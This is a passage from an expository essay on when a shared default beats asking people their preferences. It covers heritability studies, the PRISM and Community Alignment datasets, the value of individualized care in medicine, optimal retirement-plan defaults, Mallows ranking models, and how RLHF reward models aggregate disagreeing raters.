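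They then ran their own experiment with 560 pairs of Australian adult twins, 401 of them identical. Participants completed 15 tasks involving risk, uncertainty and delay, and the researchers paid them according to their choices in one task picked at random. Because each person made many similar choices, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation was error and remove it. After this correction, genes accounted for 36 to 48 percent of the variation in risk aversion, depending on the measure, and shared family environment for another 8 to 15 percent. The later journal version, *An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making*, likewise concludes that simpler measures exaggerate the role of individual experience.

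The results for patience depend heavily on the statistical model. In the researchers' preferred model, genes explained none of the variation and shared environment explained 33 percent. When they stopped adjusting for risk aversion, the estimated influence shifted from shared environment to genes. The adjustment matters because someone who takes money now may be impatient or may get little extra satisfaction from a larger sum, and without it the two can be confused. The sample was 81 percent female and all participants had volunteered for a twin registry, so the exact percentages may not hold for other populations.

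These figures suggest a limit to how much background information could tell an elicitor about a client's preferences. Identical twins have the same age, sex, parents and genes, and usually the same childhood home. Taken at face value, the risk estimates imply that these shared factors leave between 37 and 56 percent of the stable variation unexplained. Stigler and Becker would look for the source of this remaining variation in the twins' different experiences and circumstances, which an elicitor would have to ask about.

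### Preferences over AI answers

Risk and patience are broad traits, whereas an AI assistant has to choose an answer to a particular request. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to have conversations with 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant first described their background and said what they wanted from a language model. Then, across 8,011 conversations, participants wrote their own opening messages, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models are now old, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest, but the disagreements between participants are still informative.

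Participants disagreed more about the importance of some model qualities than others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. An assistant could therefore reasonably start by assuming that a new user wants accurate answers, but it would have much less reason to assume anything about whether the user wants it to share their values.

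No model suited a majority. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others picked at random, compared with 25 percent by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a participant might have chosen differently on another day or if the same models had produced slightly different replies.

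Rankings also varied with where participants came from. One model fell seven places in Asia relative to its overall rank, and another rose seven places in Africa. However, ranks can shift a lot when models' scores are close, and the researchers found that even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Personal characteristics partly predicted what people talked about. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel. But people from different backgrounds also asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, and still disagreed about which answers were best.

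The preferences participants stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. An assistant that asks new users to describe their ideal answer may therefore learn less than expected. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized models, still uses the data because few other datasets link people's profiles and stated preferences to their judgments of actual conversations.

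Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested disagreement about values more directly. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, three of the answers differed either in how traditional or secular they were or in how much they emphasized security over self-expression. The fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

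People's preferences varied widely along both dimensions in all five countries, but the spread was similar across countries, so a person's country predicted little about which values they preferred in an answer. The two dimensions come from the World Values Survey, where they explain much of the difference between countries, but the researchers had not assumed that they would do the same for AI answers. The researchers suggest that everyday requests bring out national differences less than questions about God or abortion do.

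The spread within countries probably includes a lot of noise. If the requests were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each person answered about seven on each. The main analysis excluded cases where someone chose the model's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61 percent of the time. That leaves roughly three choices per dimension for a typical American, so few that people would differ widely even if they all chose at random. The similarity between countries is more reliable because it is based on thousands of people in each.

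People were content with the ordinary answer 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. This suggests that a shared starting point can suit one country's users much better than another's, though the figures do not show whether Indian participants disliked the answer's values, style or translation.

Zhang and colleagues also show how the available answers can hide disagreement, much as the narrow range of gambles did in the study of losses. When they drew sets of four answers from language models in the usual way, an average of only 15 percent of each model's sets included a traditional answer. If a set had none, a user who wanted one had to choose something else, and the data would record that choice as their preference. Asking the model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent. They used this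 method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which should make it easier to tell a person's lasting preferences from noise.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about which characteristics matter. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* compares how people in different groups rank language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

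*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) instead finds that sex, education and cultural region are the most consistent predictors of the values people say they want from AI, and that age matters only occasionally. Men were less likely than women to ask for friendship and love, and the difference was smaller for politeness and creativity. Both results could be right, because the ranking study looked at which models people prefer and this one at what they say they value, and PRISM found only a weak connection between the two. The ranking study also did not compare people by education. Neither the rank changes nor the separate effects of sex show what share of individual variation an assistant could predict, so they are weak grounds for choosing a new user's answer by age or sex.

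### Differences that matter for a decision

A survey can show that preferences differ without showing that an elicitor should treat people differently. On the example flight route, travelers should take the direct flight if they value an hour at more than $30. Two travelers who value an hour at $35 and $65 should therefore both take it, despite the large difference between them, while two who value an hour at $28 and $32 should take different flights. The $30 threshold depends on the prices and durations of the two flights, so a survey of travelers would not reveal it.

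Surveys also tend to leave out how much a person loses by getting the wrong option. The 45 percent figure from PRISM counts a participant as preferring another model whether she rated it one point higher or fifty. If most people's second choice is nearly as good as their first, an assistant could give everyone the same model with little loss. If a minority strongly dislikes the popular model, the same percentage would be a good reason to ask people which they prefer.

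## The decision theory of when a shared starting point is good enough

Treating everyone alike can lead to a large loss or almost none, depending on how widely preferences vary and which options are available. Decision theorists calculate this loss by comparing one decision for everybody with a separate decision for each person.

### The cost of one decision for everyone

Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, consider a planner who can impose the same option on everybody. Even the best such option falls short of giving each person what suits them by

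loss = E[max u] − max E[u]

where E means the average over people. For the first term, the planner finds each person's highest utility and then takes the average. For the second, the planner averages the utility of each option over everybody and then picks the best option. The loss is never negative, and it is zero if one option is best for everyone.

Suppose three travelers on the example route value an hour at $20, $40 and $75. Relative to the connecting flight, the direct flight is worth 2v − 60 dollars to a traveler who values an hour at v dollars, so it is worth −$20, $20 and $90 to these three. Booking direct for all of them gives an average of $30, while giving the first traveler the connection instead raises the average to about $36.67. Treating them alike therefore loses about $6.67 per booking on average, and the entire loss falls on the first traveler.

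The same calculation works for the two larger populations, in which the value of an hour follows a bell curve with a mean of $45. The direct flight is then worth $30 on average, with a standard deviation s equal to twice that of v. Booking direct for everyone costs

loss = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], with z = 30/s

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. In the varied population, where v has a standard deviation of $20, s is 40 and z is 0.75, so the loss is about $5.25 a booking. In the similar population, where v has a standard deviation of $5, it is less than half a cent.

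Manski and Sheshinski show that, when there are two options, the loss equals the share of people who would be better off with the other option, multiplied by their average gain from switching. In the varied population, 23 percent of travelers would be better off with the slower flight, by about $23 each. In the similar population, only about one traveler in 740 would be better off with it, by less than $3.

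The assistant can compare these losses with the cost of asking. A question that takes a minute costs a traveler who values an hour at $45 about 75 cents. The assistant should ask in the varied population, where a perfectly accurate answer is worth $5.25, and book the direct flight without asking in the similar one.

A shared decision can be costly even when preferences vary little. If the direct flight cost $90 more instead of $60, the average traveler would be indifferent between the two flights, and half of all travelers would be better off with each. Booking direct for everyone would then cost about $4 a booking even in the similar population, and about $16 in the varied one. The cost depends on how many people fall on each side of the threshold and how far from it they are.

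Adding up gains and losses in this way requires comparing utilities between people, a problem Harsanyi studied. Dollars are an imperfect common measure. A traveler may value an hour at $20 because $60 is a lot of money to her, rather than because two hours matter little. An average can also hide a severe loss to a few people. If one traveler in a thousand cannot sit for long without a break and would lose the equivalent of $3,000 on the direct flight, that adds only $3 to the average loss. An assistant should probably ask about such needs even if the average alone would not justify the question.

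### The expected value of individualized care

Health economists make the same comparison and call it the expected value of individualized care (EVIC). Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, define it as the potential value of telling doctors individual patients' preferences so they can choose treatments accordingly. The utility in the formula becomes net benefit, which is the money value of a patient's health under a treatment minus the treatment's cost.

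Two patients with identical medical prospects may need different treatments because their preferences differ. Suppose surgery would extend a patient's life from 10 years to 11 but leave him incontinent. If he considers a year with incontinence worth 0.95 of a healthy year, surgery gives him the equivalent of 11 × 0.95, or 10.45, healthy years, so he should have it. A patient who puts the figure at 0.85 gets only 9.35 and should not. Heath and Pechlivanoglou (2022) point out in *Prioritizing Research in an Era of Personalized Medicine* that EVIC calculations of this kind assume patients differ only in their preferences.

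Basu and Meltzer estimated that choosing the cost-effective treatment for each 65-year-old American with prostate cancer would be worth about $70 million a year, compared with about $0.7 million for finding out which single treatment is most cost-effective on average. A health system that paid only for research into the best treatment for the group would therefore miss almost all of the gain. The $70 million is a potential value before subtracting the cost of finding out what patients want, and doctors who already consider preferences have captured some of it. Basu and Meltzer recommend that future studies allow for this.

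Insurance can nearly eliminate the gain, because asking people what they want improves the decision only if their answers reflect what the options cost. Patients and doctors who do not bear the difference in cost between treatments have no reason to weigh it. They may choose a much more expensive treatment for a slight improvement in health, and the extra spending then cancels out the benefit of matching treatments to preferences. Something similar happens on the flight route if an employer pays the fare. Practically every traveler would prefer to save two hours at no personal cost, including those who value an hour at $10, so the assistant could ask everyone and still book direct flights for nearly all of them.

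van Gestel, Grutters and colleagues, in *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care*, argue that EVIC is most informative when it is close to zero. It is an upper limit on what individual decisions can achieve, so a figure near zero means that no questionnaire or test, however good, would improve average results by much. A high figure is harder to interpret, because the differences between patients may be impossible to discover in time. In a simulation of glaucoma treatment, the total EVIC was €580 per patient, but the characteristics that doctors knew when they chose a treatment accounted for very little of it. A test that predicted how fast the disease would progress could be worthwhile, but only if it cost less than €130 per patient.

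A high EVIC is more promising when it comes from differences in patients' preferences than from differences in their responses to treatment. Nobody can observe how the same patient would fare under both treatments, and Heath and Pechlivanoglou show that estimates of the gain depend heavily on what analysts assume about those outcomes. A doctor can at least ask patients what they prefer, although those who have not yet formed a preference may be unable to say.

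An elicitor may also capture part of the gain without asking anything. *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis* (Espinoza, Manca and colleagues, 2014) separates the value of using existing evidence about differences between groups from the value of collecting more. If the flight assistant already knows that business travelers usually value an hour at well over $30 and students usually at less, it can treat the two groups differently from the start. The value of a question is then the loss that remains within each group.

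### Errors in answers and choices

The figure of $5.25 assumes that the assistant learns exactly what an hour is worth to each traveler. If travelers' answers instead contain random errors with a standard deviation of $20, error accounts for half the variation in answers in the varied population, about the same share as in the survey questions on risk and patience.

If the assistant takes every answer literally, and books the connection for anyone who gives a figure below $30, the gain over booking direct for everyone falls from $5.25 to about 87 cents, or about 12 cents after subtracting 75 cents for the question. If it instead combines each answer with what it knows about the population, and so gives less weight to extreme answers, the gain is about $2.10.

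In the similar population, an assistant that takes each traveler's answer literally does worse than one that asks nobody and treats everyone alike. About 23 percent of travelers would give a figure below $30, nearly all of them by mistake. The assistant would book them the slower flight, which would cost them an average of about $27 each. Averaged over all bookings, the loss compared with asking nobody would be about $6.26 per booking, even before counting the time the question takes.

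A medical simulation had a similar result with predictions of risk instead of preferences. *Understanding the Value of Individualized Information* (Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) compared two drugs for a possible heart attack, using models that predict each patient's risk. When a model was well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks matched how often events occurred, choosing a drug for each patient individually was worth between $0 and $700 per person. With a badly calibrated model, the value ranged from a gain of $600 to a loss of $600.

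Some of the badly calibrated models did more harm as they became slightly better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and helped only once they were much better at it. One plausible reason is that a model that barely distinguishes between patients gives them all much the same treatment, whereas a slightly better one moves more of them across a misplaced threshold. *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* likewise warns of a "tipping point" beyond which dividing patients into ever smaller groups on limited evidence creates too much uncertainty to guide decisions.

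People can also make mistakes when they choose for themselves. Manski and Sheshinski prove that if people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, imposing the best single option is at least as good as letting them choose. They also consider people who choose what is best for them with probability α and otherwise choose without regard to their preferences.

On the flight route, suppose that travelers who are not choosing carefully pick either flight with equal probability. Compared with booking direct for everyone, free choice gains $5.25 when travelers choose carefully and loses $15 on average when they don't, because half the time they pick a flight that is $30 worse for the average traveler. In the varied population, free choice is better only if

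5.25 × α > 15 × (1 − α)

which requires α to be above about 74 percent. In the similar population, it would have to be above 99.9 percent.

How often people choose well depends partly on how much effort it takes. In an experiment described in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), about 24 percent of participants missed their preferred option when considering the options took a lot of effort, compared with 17 percent when it took moderate effort and 4 percent when it took little. These percentages do not show how much the participants lost. Manski and Sheshinski find the same gap throughout behavioral economics, where researchers have documented mistakes much more thoroughly than they have measured their consequences. The loss can be small, as when a traveler who values an hour at $31 mistakenly takes the connection and loses only $2.

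### Defaults, procrastination and active decisions

Some decisions made for everyone are binding. Willis, Nilsson and Neslusan, in *A Review of Heterogeneity in Comparative Economic Analysis*, note that insurers' coverage rules, which are based on evidence about whole populations, may restrict the treatments available to patients who differ from the average. A default is less restrictive because people can change it. The loss from a default that doesn't suit someone depends on how long they keep it and how hard it is to switch.

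*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models this for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. The paper also contains data from a company that changed its enrollment procedure, but the model doesn't depend on that data and applies to other settings.

Each worker has a best savings rate, s, and starts at the employer's default rate, d. For every period that the worker stays at the default, the loss is

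L = κ × (s − d)²

where κ sets how serious a wrong savings rate is. Because the distance is squared, being 10 percentage points from the best rate is four times as bad as being 5 points from it.

The worker can switch to the best rate at any time and only has to do so once, but switching takes time and effort, c. The amount c varies randomly from period to period within a fixed range, since people are busier in some weeks than in others. A worker whose default is nearly right may therefore do well to wait for a less busy week before switching.

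The model represents procrastination with a number β between 0 and 1. Workers count today's burdens in full but multiply all later burdens by β. If β is 1, they treat today and tomorrow alike. If β is 0.5, an hour of paperwork today seems twice as bad as the same hour next month, so they put it off, and next month they are tempted to put it off again.

A worker changes the rate when today's cost is low enough. If φ is the total loss the worker can expect from the start of a period, then

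φ = P(act) × (average cost when acting) + P(wait) × (L + φ)

A worker who acts bears the cost c and has no further losses, while one who waits loses L and then faces the same choice again. The worker acts when c is below β × (L + φ), so a lower β means a longer wait. Carroll and colleagues leave β out when they judge how well off the worker is, because they regard present bias as a mistake rather than part of what the worker really wants.

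The table gives the total expected loss for workers at different distances from the default. It uses values from one of the paper's illustrations, with costs spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.75 and κ equal to 100. Workers who had to act immediately would incur an average cost of 1.

| Distance from default to best rate | Loss without procrastination (β = 1) | Loss with strong procrastination (β = 0.5) |
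|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 5 points | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| 10 points | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 16 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Workers who do not procrastinate never lose more than 1, because they wait only when waiting is worthwhile. For them, a default is at least as good as having to choose at once. Procrastinators do well if the default is close to their best rate. They also avoid the worst losses if it is so far away that even they act at once. They lose most in between, where the default hurts them but they still put off changing it.

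The employer knows how workers' best rates are distributed but not any individual worker's best rate, and chooses the default that minimizes the average loss. Carroll and colleagues assume that best rates are spread evenly over some range. They model an active decision, in which every worker must state a choice, as a default so unattractive that everyone leaves it immediately.

"Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions" proves that if workers procrastinate at all, the best policy is always one of three: a central default, an offset default, or an active decision. A central default is in the middle of the range of savings rates that workers want. An offset default is toward one end, so that workers near it can wait for a convenient time to switch, while those at the other end are far enough away to act at once. A savings rate of zero can work this way if many employees want to save little or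 nothing through the plan and others want to save a lot. An active decision requires workers to choose a rate themselves.

When people procrastinate severely (low β), an active decision is best however similar they are. Otherwise, if their best rates differ little, a central default is best. As the rates differ more, an offset default becomes best for people who procrastinate only slightly, and an active decision becomes best for those who procrastinate more.

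For the strong procrastinators in the table, the best policy depends on how widely their best rates vary. If those rates cover a range of 10 percentage points, nobody is more than 5 points from a central default, and the average loss is about 0.79, compared with 1 for an active decision. If the range is 20 points, the average loss under a central default rises to about 1.03, and an active decision becomes the best policy. In a 2007 draft, Carroll and colleagues also considered people who wrongly believe that they will stop procrastinating, and found that such beliefs strengthen the case for active decisions.

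These results conflict with a simpler rule from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized the use of defaults in public policy. They suggested that a good default minimizes the number of people who opt out. In the model, an offset default or an active decision can be better because it makes people act. Few opt-outs may mean that people are satisfied or that they keep putting off the change. A strong procrastinator who is 5 points from the default has only a 28 percent chance of leaving it in any period, although an immediate choice would be better for her on average. An employer who counted opt-outs after the first period would see 72 percent of such workers still at the default and might conclude that it suited them.

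The model also covers employers who can predict part of what each worker wants and set different defaults for different groups. The relevant spread is then the one within each group. Age, sex and country predict individual preferences poorly, so defaults based on them may narrow the spread only a little.

Its main weakness is that it assumes workers keep comparing the cost of acting with the benefit. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people probably go for long periods without thinking about their retirement accounts. An offset default relies on workers leaving it quickly, but if they aren't thinking about their accounts, even a very bad default may not prompt them to leave. Explicitly asking them for a choice would then be more attractive.

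### Situations that favor a shared default

A shared default is better than a question when asking would burden people more than it would help them. This can happen because the default suits nearly everybody, because a poor fit does little harm, or because asking is burdensome or gives unreliable answers.

A shared starting point is most clearly good enough when one option is at least as good as the others in every respect that anyone cares about. If the direct flight were also cheaper and the flights were otherwise the same, the assistant could book it for everyone without knowing what an hour is worth to them. An option can also be best for nearly everyone without being better in every respect. If the direct flight cost only $4 more, it would suit anybody who valued an hour at more than $2, which is nearly every traveler in either population. *The Paradigm Shift From Patient to Health Consumer*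 gives vaccines for everyone and no scans for some kinds of low back pain as examples of uniform rules in health care. It objects that uniform treatment leaves some patients worse off. The strength of that objection depends on how much patients' priorities affect which treatment is best, and it is weakest where one treatment is better on any reasonable set of priorities.

More often, people agree on the direction of an attribute but not on how much it matters. Nearly all travelers prefer a lower fare and a shorter trip, other things being equal. An assistant that assumes this can discard a flight that costs more and takes longer than the direct one, and can cut a long list to a few reasonable candidates. It still cannot choose between the direct flight and the connection, because that depends on how the traveler weighs fare against time. When people disagree about the direction, as with window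 and aisle seats, the average preference may be close to zero and describe hardly anyone. A shared assumption is then of little use, but users can easily answer a question about which they prefer.

Errors matter less when they are easy to reverse. If a traveler who dislikes the booking can switch flights with $5 worth of trouble, nobody who notices the mistake needs to lose more than $5, and the average loss in the varied population falls from $5.25 to about $1.04. That is close to the 75-cent cost of a question, and since answers contain errors, asking may no longer be worthwhile. This calculation assumes that travelers act promptly. Procrastinators may keep a bad default for a long time even if changing it takes five minutes, so an elicitor should consider how many people will reverse a mistake as well as how many could.

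A default also makes more sense when questions are burdensome, especially when there are many small decisions. Few people would want to answer a question about every setting on a new phone, even if each answer would improve something slightly. Questions can also be burdensome for a single important decision, such as whether to have a prenatal test. Because the stakes there are also high, it is usually better to ask only about matters that could change the recommendation than to rely on a default.

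In the last situation, users know less than the person who sets the default. Carroll and colleagues assume in their model that workers know their own best savings rate, and they think this is roughly true. Workers have different incomes, families and other savings, and know more about these than their employer does. But many people know little about how to divide the money among investments, and may even take the default as advice. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend a default for investments, which an employer can combine with an active decision about how much to save.

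Knowing more facts does not help a planner know what a person values. An employer may know which fund has the lowest fees without knowing how large a loss an employee could bear. A planner can use a default to supply facts that people lack, but should leave them free to decide according to their own priorities.

A planner may also know less than it seems about whether people need help. Manski and Sheshinski describe a planner who knows how often each of two treatments, A and B, succeeds but not how well patients would choose between them. If each treatment works for half of all patients, A and B might work for entirely different people. Free choice would then cure everyone if all patients chose correctly, and no one if they all chose wrongly. If each treatment works for 90 percent of patients, free choice must cure between 80 and 100 percent. The planner can then impose either treatment and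 know that the result is within 10 percentage points of what free choice would achieve.

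## Building a starting point from other people's preferences

An elicitor that starts from shared preferences usually gets them from records of what earlier users chose, ranked or said. It can reduce those records to one typical set of preferences, which takes little data, or keep some of the differences between people, which takes more.

### One ranking and a measure of spread

The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, describes a whole population with a reference ranking of the options and one number, the dispersion φ. Rankings become rarer the further they are from the reference:

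P(ranking) = φ^d ÷ Z

Here d is the number of pairs of options that a ranking puts in the opposite order from the reference, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 0, everyone holds the reference ranking, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally common, so the reference is useless.

Suppose a route has a direct flight, a connecting flight and an overnight flight, and the reference ranking puts them in that order. Of the six possible rankings, one matches the reference, two differ from it in one pair, two differ in two pairs, and one reverses it completely. So

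Z = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³

and the share of people with exactly the reference ranking is 1/Z. That is 82 percent at a dispersion of 0.1 and 38 percent at 0.5. An assistant that only has to book one flight will do better than this, because travelers who swap the last two flights still want the first. The direct flight is the favorite of 90 percent of travelers at 0.1 and of 57 percent at 0.5. With ten options instead of three, only 39 percent of people hold the exact reference ranking at 0.1, and about one in 300 at 0.5.

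Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, estimate the model from any collection of pairwise comparisons, so nobody has to rank every option. But the model has a single dispersion number, so people in it are exactly as likely to disagree about the first and second options as about the ninth and tenth. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) tested the model against Japanese restaurant customers' rankings of sushi. For some pairs of sushi, the model systematically overestimated how often people preferred one to the other, and for other pairs it underestimated this.

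One remedy is to assume several groups, each with its own reference ranking and dispersion. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) fitted six groups to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which were expected to differ with regional food culture. In the published version, Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2018) predict a person's group and missing preferences from a ranking of some of the items. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lets each person belong partly to several groups, which requires at least two comparisons from everybody.

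### What an average represents

A reference ranking or an average may match hardly anyone's preferences. If half of a company's employees want to save nothing through its pension plan and half want to save 10 percent of their pay, the average is 5 percent, which none of them wants.

If half of employees want to save 0 percent and half want to save 10 percent, 5 percent is the best single rate when the harm from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error, as in Carroll and colleagues' model of retirement saving. At 5 percent, everyone is 5 points off, so the average squared error is 25. A rate of 0 or 10 percent would suit half the employees but leave the rest 10 points off, for an average of 50. If the harm grows in proportion to the error, every rate from 0 to 10 percent is equally good. And if people consider any rate more than two points off a complete failure, either extreme is better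 than 5 percent, because it suits half the employees while 5 percent suits none. An elicitor therefore needs some idea of how harm grows with the size of the error before averaging people's preferences.

Averaging utilities can also give a different answer from counting votes. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer option A to option B by 1 unit of utility, and 40 percent prefer B to A by 10 units. A wins the vote, but B gives more utility on average, by

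0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units per person

This assumes that one person's unit of utility is comparable with another's, which raises the problem of interpersonal comparison that Harsanyi studied. Even if the units are comparable, a list of who chose what is not enough to compare them, because the choices would be the same whether the minority cares ten times as much as the majority or hardly at all.

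### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Developers of AI assistants run into this difficulty with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. To fit the scores, they usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model:

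P(a chosen over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r(a) is the score of answer a. The bigger the gap between two scores, the more often people should choose the better answer. Since there is one score for everybody, the reward model is a set of reference preferences estimated from data, and it treats disagreement between people as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what these scores represent when people disagree. If developers draw the pairs at random and collect enough comparisons, the scores rank the options by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. This is because the best-fitting scores reproduce each option's overall win rate, and a higher score always implies a higher win rate against the other options.

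*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose we again have options A and B, and add an option C that everyone considers worse than B. The 60 percent rank them A, B, C, and the 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40 percent against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although it would score A above B without C.

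In this case the Borda count happens to pick the option with the higher average utility. But if the 40 percent preferred B to A by only 0.1 units, A would have the higher average utility, while every comparison would stay the same, and so would the reward model's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it has.

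They also show that the Borda count and average utility generally agree when people's departures from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each. Their example violates this condition. An assistant helps high school students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Trained on pooled comparisons, the assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

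A Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with the share of options that person ranks below it, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. This is bad for the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. Raters who understand the rule may also misreport their preferences to influence the result.

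They tested an alternative that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. The data came from raters who had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both sets scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick an assistant, compared with 4 percent when trained on the harmlessness data alone. The alternative was given no information about which instructions each rater had followed, but it found much more disagreement in the combined data than in either set. Choosing answers by the low end of their range reduced the share of prompts where the harmful answer won from 25 to 13 percent in the better version of the alternative, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The disagreement here was between two sets of instructions, which may be easier to detect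 than disagreement between people.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half of it.

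Every user in their analysis has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(user chooses x over y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y)))

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With one comparison from each user and a large number of options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

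even with unlimited users. If the assistant is free to give any answer, the distortion of RLHF is above D but at most D².

| β | Chance of choosing the best option over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for RLHF (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes help show how strong their preferences are. People often make mistakes when two options are nearly equal and rarely when one is far better. If nobody ever made mistakes, a slight preference would look the same as an overwhelming one.

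A numerical example with β = 5 illustrates the population used in the proof. About 20 percent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer, while the remaining 80 percent get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison between two answers is then almost exactly even, so the data give no reason to single out A. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, 2.5 times the 0.08 that each other answer provides.

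Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee, D. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time, instead of scoring answers. Its advantage over RLHF grows when developers keep the trained assistant close to the original model, as they normally do. Under this constraint, NLHF's guarantee still holds, but RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. A reward model cannot fit all the comparisons of a divided population at once, so it fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. The constraint may then force the assistant to choose between answers that the reward model has scored inaccurately.

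These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in actual populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested the idea on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured the result with separate ratings. NLHF had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst, meaning that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28 percent more utility than NLHF did. Their own method, which can serve different mixes to different groups, lowered the distortion to 1.08.

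The method gives every group on a list the same guarantee that NLHF gives the population as a whole, even if the groups overlap. It can do better if members of a group share a favorite. Developers have to draw up the list in advance, and a group that makes up 1 percent of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10 percent. Age, sex and country were poor predictors of preferences in the surveys, so groups based on users' settings or past instructions seem more promising.

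Richer data would also help. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person compared the same pairs many times, the answers would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, as long as the random error in each answer was independent. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how much repetition that takes. In practice, people who see the same pair twice may remember their first answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose, since quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify hidden types of rater, because pairwise choices alone are not enough.

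### Clusters of utility functions

Complete utility functions from earlier users show how strongly each person felt, so an elicitor that has them can avoid many of these problems. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) sorted such functions into clusters, then looked for a few easy questions that would place a new patient in one of them. They used a simplified model of prenatal testing for Down's syndrome and 55 complete utility functions, each covering 22 outcomes.

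Their measure of distance depends on the decision at hand. The utility loss of one person with respect to another is what the first would lose by following the strategy that is best for the second:

loss(u, u′) = EU(best strategy for u) − EU(best strategy for u′)

with both expected utilities, EU, calculated from the first person's utility function u. The distance between two people is the average of the losses in the two directions. On the example flight route, the distance between travelers who value an hour at $35 and $65 is zero, because both should fly direct. Travelers at $28 and $32 are $4 apart, because each would lose $4 by taking the other's flight.

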